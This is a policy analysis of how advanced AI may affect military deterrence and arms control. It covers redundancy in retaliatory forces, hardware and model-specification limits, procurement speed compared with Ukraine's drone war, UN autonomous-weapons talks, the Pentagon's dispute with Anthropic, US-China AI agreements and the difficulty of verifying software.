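A country that doesn't know which of its weapons a breakthrough might defeat can keep several kinds. Pruet and colleagues say the importance of resilience, redundancy and "diversified pathways for projecting power" depends on questions nobody can answer yet, such as how much AI will speed up military science. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with such a wide range of tools that no attacker could imagine escaping punishment.

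Suppose a breakthrough has a 20 per cent chance of defeating any one type of retaliatory force. A country that relies on submarines alone has a 20 per cent chance of being unable to retaliate. With three types that depend on unrelated technologies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.8 per cent. But if the three types share a command network that has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of being unable to retaliate rises to about 11 per cent. Adding a fourth type of force would then help much less than building a second way to send orders.

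The main drawback is that the additional tools may be too weak or too threatening. A cyberattack would be a weak response to the destruction of a city. Long-range conventional missiles are more powerful, but a rival might see them as preparation for a first strike. Each additional force also needs its own crews, training and safeguards, so the country will have less money for each force.

### Limits built into machines

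A leading country might try to calm its rivals by promising not to use AI to overthrow them. But Delaney argues that once the country had a decisive advantage, no outside pressure could make it keep the promise, so the restraint would have to be built into the technology beforehand.

Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its model specifications, the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The rule would require models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. Delaney thinks the American government may be unwilling to restrict itself this much. China would also have to trust that American models followed the rule, because a published specification doesn't prove that a secret model follows it.

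Limits on hardware may be easier to check. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Designers could also limit what a chip or weapon can do. For example, they might build a chip that doesn't work in clusters above a certain size, or give an underwater drone a battery too small for it to follow submarines into the open ocean.

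The longer such a limit takes to remove, the more it reassures a rival. If the owner needs two years to rebuild its drones, and the rival can develop a countermeasure in one, the rival can wait. If the owner can remove the limit in an afternoon with a software update, it offers almost no reassurance.

American nuclear warheads have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. Horowitz suggests that countries might share similar safety technology for AI, although it is unclear how they could do so without making each other's weapons more effective. The nuclear locks protect against theft and disobedient officers, but they would not reassure an enemy who fears that the president will order an attack, because the president's order releases the codes.

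### If the feared weapon never arrives

A government choosing among these responses has to consider that the weapon may not be real. The table gives a rough judgement of how each response would turn out.

| Response | If the weapon never arrives | If it arrives suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening sabotage | Nuclear powers may fight over a mistake | May delay the rival, if the threat is believable |
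| Resilience and countermeasures | Still reduce harm from ordinary attacks and accidents | Reduce the damage, though perhaps not enough |
| Several ways to retaliate | Still deter other attacks, at a high cost | Work unless one breakthrough defeats them all |
| Built-in limits | Sacrifice some capabilities but may reduce mistrust | Work only if nobody can remove them quickly |
| Larger arsenals | Cost money and may provoke rivals | Work unless one method finds every weapon |
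| Launching on warning in a hurry | Adds a risk of accidental war for nothing | May save some missiles in silos |

Resilience is the best option because its benefits depend least on whether the forecast is right. A power grid that recovers quickly is useful against a superhuman hacker, an ordinary criminal or a storm. In July 2026, researchers at RAND similarly described resilience as a hedge against several uncertainties about AI and a possible source of national advantage. Keeping several ways to retaliate also works reasonably well, provided they do not look like preparations for a first strike.

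Resilience takes years to build, while a president can put forces on a launch-on-warning posture in a day. If a government delays the slower measures until it is frightened, only the dangerous ones may still be available.

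## Can institutions keep pace?

Armed forces can adapt within months when their weapons are cheap and quickly used up, as Ukraine and Russia have done with drones. Replacing a fleet of submarines takes decades, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. Some of this delay is by choice, and governments could reverse it. But even fast institutions can respond only to what they notice, and new software and secret research are hard to detect.

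### Two clocks

Planners who order a submarine have to guess what science will make possible over its whole service life. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos compare this to keeping two clocks in step, one for the pace at which a country develops its defences and one for the pace of science, which determines what its adversaries can do. The United States expects to keep Columbia-class submarines, F-35 fighters and its next land-based nuclear missile in service until late in this century. Such plans assume that science will advance at roughly its past speed, and the researchers argue that AI will make that assumption wrong.

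They also complain that the government can hardly use the most powerful AI models for its most important defence work, because it lacks the computers and buys things too slowly. In China, they say, AI companies already work closely with the armed forces. They want the American weapons laboratories to set up a separate organisation, shielded from existing procedures, to try out new ways of working.

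Researchers disagree about whether AI will speed up military science this much. If it does, defence will fall behind only if it can't speed up too.

### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate the problem. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century of progress would take place by 2040, bringing sensing to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues calculate that sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life, which implies retirement around 2080.

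The table shows what happens with smaller speed-ups.

| Speed of research from 2030 | Level reached by 2040 (year expected at the old speed) | When sensing reaches the level expected in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2040 | 2080 |
| Twice as fast | 2050 | 2055 |
| Five times as fast | 2080 | 2040 |
| Ten times as fast | 2130 | 2035 |

Even if research only doubled in speed, the sensors of 2080 would arrive when the last boats still had about 25 years to serve.

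But the amount of progress made in a year of research varies. Nobody knows how good undersea sensors would have been by 2130 at the old pace. A century of research might produce sensors that can find submarines across an ocean, or sensors with only slightly longer range than today's. Research into hiding submarines could also speed up.

The example also understates what the submarine's owner can do. The hull and reactor stay the same for decades, but a navy can update software, change patrol areas and put out decoys. Its ability to keep pace depends on how long it takes to field a countermeasure, which may be far less than the time it takes to build a submarine. The navy would be in real trouble only if the new sensors relied on something it could not change, such as the size of the hull.

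### What officials told OpenAI

For the same paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, including former senior defence officials, four people from nuclear weapons laboratories and OpenAI's own chief economist. None felt able to predict how AI would change international security.

Several interviewees thought that adopting AI would be harder than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee said that officials had heard the facts about AI but had "a visceral belief gap", meaning that they did not yet feel those facts strongly enough to act. Pruet and colleagues think that officials need to experiment with the technology themselves.

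Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, blamed "massive uncertainty", saying that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The second claim is out of date, since AI proved famous theorems in 2026, but experts still disagree about how AI will change warfare. Pruet and colleagues suspect that this disagreement has created "a period of false stability", in which governments put off expensive changes because nobody can show that they are necessary. They add that much of the argument about timing is now between two years and ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

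The OpenAI researchers think the biggest near-term problem is that no programme or organisation coordinates the research that could settle these questions. Universities, think tanks and AI companies hold workshops and conferences, but none of them can do the work alone. The researchers also suggest measuring how long a government would need to bring its country's computers into national service in an emergency. A country with many scattered private data centres might be slower than a rival with fewer.

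A company that sells AI has an interest in governments being told to adopt it faster. But Mitre, who works for RAND, similarly told the Senate that adoption matters more than invention.

### How Ukraine and Russia adapt

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how fast armed forces can change when they have to. The times below are approximate.

| Problem | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Jammers cut the radio links of FPV drones | Drones on fibre-optic cables | About a year |
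| The same jammers | AI guidance in large numbers | About three years |
| Russia launches mass Shahed attacks from autumn 2022 | Ukraine makes interceptor drones in large numbers | Over two years |
| Interceptor drones catch propeller-driven Shaheds | Russia launches jet-powered drones in large numbers | About a year |
| Jet-powered drones outrun the interceptors | Ukraine raises its interception rate from 55 to 77 per cent | About two months |

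Ukraine responded fastest with the aircraft, guns and missiles it already had. New kinds of weapon took a year or more to reach the front in large numbers, even in a war for national survival.

Drones are cheap enough to waste, so engineers can test unfinished designs at the front. Pilots record most flights and can often tell within hours whether a change worked. Many Ukrainian units buy directly from manufacturers, and the government awards units points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on more drones. Russia has kept up with a more centralised system, so Ukraine's way of buying drones can't fully explain how quickly drones have improved.

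Both armies also lose drones so quickly that they never have to scrap an old fleet. A unit that uses up its stock in two months can be fully equipped with a new model two months after the factory switches to it. A navy that keeps each submarine for 40 years replaces only about an eighth of its fleet in five years.

This speed reduces quality. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received had faults that kept them on the ground. An army can tolerate that failure rate in $500 drones but not in nuclear warheads.

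### American efforts to buy drones

The United States has tried to copy some of this in peacetime. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered only hundreds in that time. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

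The latest effort is Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The nearest deadlines, to consult Congress by the end of December and choose a commander by 7 January, concern people and legal powers rather than deliveries of drones.

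Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create the command under existing law but may need legislation to give it its own budget and purchasing powers. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command. In the meantime, a small Pentagon office can recommend how to spend money on drones and can test a purchasing process, similar to Ukraine's, that connects operators, developers and manufacturers.

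The Pentagon has allowed a year to set up a headquarters, while Ukraine's recovery against jet-powered drones took about two months. The comparison is a little unfair, since a headquarters should last for decades and the United States is not fighting for survival.

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war. By the end, the French had good cannon, which the longbow could not match.

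### How much of the slowness is a choice?

The Pentagon can remove some delays by deciding to. In autumn 2026 Hegseth issued a memo on counter-drone weapons, aimed at reforming approval processes that have historically been lengthy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the official announcement, *United States: Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), approval for equipment that has already passed its tests should take days or weeks instead of months. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days, and officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing. If the Pentagon meets these targets without more accidents, much of the earlier delay must have been avoidable.

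Other delays protect people by allowing time for careful testing and training. These should prevent accidents like the one in Kuwait, where air-defence crews shot down three American fighters by mistake.

Frequent software updates make careful review much harder. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on reviewing new weapons, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. If a drone received new software every two weeks and each version needed a ten-day review, lawyers would spend 260 days a year on that drone alone. Hegseth's memo lets the services skip repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Someone must then decide whether retraining the target-recognition software is a material change.

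Governments have been slow to replace vulnerable encryption, even though experts understood the danger well. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for breaking widely used codes with a quantum computer. As Pruet and colleagues recount, in 2015 the American standards agency announced a competition to find replacements. It published the first finished standards in 2024, and Britain's deadline for completing the switch is 2035. Part of this delay was reasonable, because nobody had a quantum computer large enough to use Shor's method. But after their AI models found new weaknesses in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to finish switching their own systems by the middle of 2027. Companies have fewer old systems to replace than governments do, but fear also makes institutions move faster.

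### Slow attackers

Attackers have slow institutions too. They also have to build weapons, train troops and persuade generals, and this gives defenders time. Suppose an attacker needs a years to turn a discovery into a working weapon, and the defender needs n years to notice the discovery and another r years to field a countermeasure. The defender is then exposed for

n + r − a

years, or not at all if the result is negative. The table uses invented figures. The last column shows what happens if AI makes both a and r ten times shorter but the defender takes as long as before to notice.

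| Discovery | a | n | r | Exposed for | Exposed for, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network of new undersea sensors | 8 years | 2 years | 5 years | Not at all | 1.7 years |
| Software that finds missile launchers in existing satellite pictures | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| Better guidance for front-line drones | 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 1 month |

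In the first row, the attacker's slowness protects the defender completely. That protection disappears when both sides speed up by the same factor. Once both are fast, the defender's exposure depends mostly on how long it takes to notice the attacker's work. Better intelligence, or an agreement that made rivals' work easier to see, would then help much more than faster procurement.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

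The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks cover weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that not all of these weapons use AI.

In November 2026 the treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The members agreed only that a group of experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International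 Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72 per cent. In practice, the countries that make the most weapons tend to object. LB.ua (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one, although it relies heavily on AI-guided drones.

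Some observers and former military officials would consider negotiating outside this framework, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). Governments did that in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries that border Russia have since left.

Even a binding treaty would not cover many of the systems that could upset deterrence, such as software that tracks submarines, breaks codes or suggests targets for an officer to approve. The law of war already applies to all of these uses and requires feasible precautions to protect civilians, but that requirement did not save the school in Minab.

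### American policy on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban any autonomous weapons, Lawfare explains, although officials and outsiders often assume that it does. The directive, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023, sets out which weapons need an additional review by senior officials before the military develops them and again before it deploys them. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop". That overstates the rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves room for argument about what is appropriate.

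American doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing them. A chapter on the future forecasts systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but this describes current practice and does not contradict the forecast.

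In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, a much faster pace than the ten-plus years between the first version and the 2023 revision. The same order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

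### The Pentagon and Anthropic

One such company, Anthropic, had already clashed with the Pentagon. It feared that the military might use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and refused to drop its restrictions. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

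Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of the company for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different legal rule, upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to block tasks the Pentagon believed the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering a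 further appeal.

The Pentagon has good reason not to depend on software that a supplier might change during a war. Anthropic can reply that it stated its limits openly, so the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. The court decided only whether the Pentagon could apply the label, not whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Unless Congress sets its own limits, private contracts will partly determine what the American military can do with AI, and one company's refusal will have little effect if its competitors agree.

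The dispute also complicates the complaint that the Pentagon adopts AI too slowly. The Pentagon chose to give up some of the most capable models available while its own policy was to get such models to the armed forces without delay.

### The United States and China

The US and China have made some progress since September 2026. Before a summit in Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold regular talks and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

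The US and Chinese official texts use different terms for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about "SI", for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version refers to AI. This difference is harmless, but governments also disagree about what "autonomy" and "safety" mean. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, wants a common dictionary of such terms, according to a UN News report that kolaking reposted as *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*.

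In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. The agreement extends one from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

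This is quick by Cold War standards. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, eighteen years after the first atomic bombs, while the AI channel came less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. The channel could be very useful after an accident like the intrusion at Hugging Face, when the victim could not tell who was responsible. But neither government would use it to disclose that it had learned to track the other's submarines.

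### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Missiles are large, and factories and silos are hard to hide from satellites. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could also visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year. Sampling works well for objects like these. If 50 out of 1,000 missiles did not comply with the rules, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50.

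Inspectors can count missiles, but that method fails for software, because the owner can remove a banned program before inspectors arrive and reinstall it when they leave. One hidden copy is enough to equip every drone in an army. Inspecting the code properly would also show a rival how to fool it, so few armed forces would agree to such inspections.

A drone's hardware often reveals little about whether software chose the target, because a drone might carry the same computer and camera only to find its way. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* describes a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that seemed to have picked the target, probably some propane tanks, after people had directed the drone to the station.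 Even with the wreckage, they could say only what the software appeared to do.

Hidden research is even harder to control. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery made in a small data centre may be essentially impossible for a rival to detect from outside. At the price Generous and colleagues gave for testing new code-breaking ideas, a million attempts would cost about $300,000, too little to stand out in any defence budget. A ban on such research without inspections would rely on trust, which failed with the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. That treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

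Treaties are easier to verify when they cover equipment, such as undersea sensors, that a country has to test and build where others can see it. Code-breaking needs no such equipment, so treaties can do very little to limit it, and governments will have to rely on stronger encryption.

### Partial agreements

Governments could still agree on measures that don't depend on reading each other's software.

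| Agreement | How others could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People decide on any use of nuclear weapons | Hardly at all, though each government has its own reasons to comply | A frightened government could abandon it secretly |
| Notifying each other of AI incidents | Compare reports with what victims observed | Nobody will report a secret success |
| No attacks on AI data centres in peacetime | Damage is visible | Sabotage can look like a fault |
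| No autonomous weapons that target people | Examine wreckage and patterns of attacks | Works only after people have died |
| Limits on underwater drones or orbiting interceptors | Count launches, ships and satellites | Underwater drones are small and partly hidden |

Mazarr's plan includes a promise not to attack AI projects. Generous and colleagues want governments to agree on when it is legal and ethical to attack AI infrastructure in war. They also ask whether AI companies and scientists could be legal targets. They accept that such norms are imperfect, but a government that knows what its rival would treat as an act of war is less likely to start a war by accident.

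The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restricting the rest. This would still let armies use AI against tanks and drones, where they want it most. It would also be easier to apply than a ban on all autonomy, because investigators can usually establish what a weapon hit even when they can't tell how the target was selected.

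Voluntary rules for companies may be quicker to agree on. Geiss's institute is developing guidelines that firms designing military AI could follow without waiting for the 128 members of the weapons convention to agree. But a government that wants a weapon can look for a supplier that ignores the guidelines or build the weapon itself.

Limits on physical equipment would lengthen warning times the most. Two navies could agree, for example, to keep underwater drones away from each other's submarine bases. If one later sent hundreds of drones there, the other could recognize the breach without knowing what software the drones carried.
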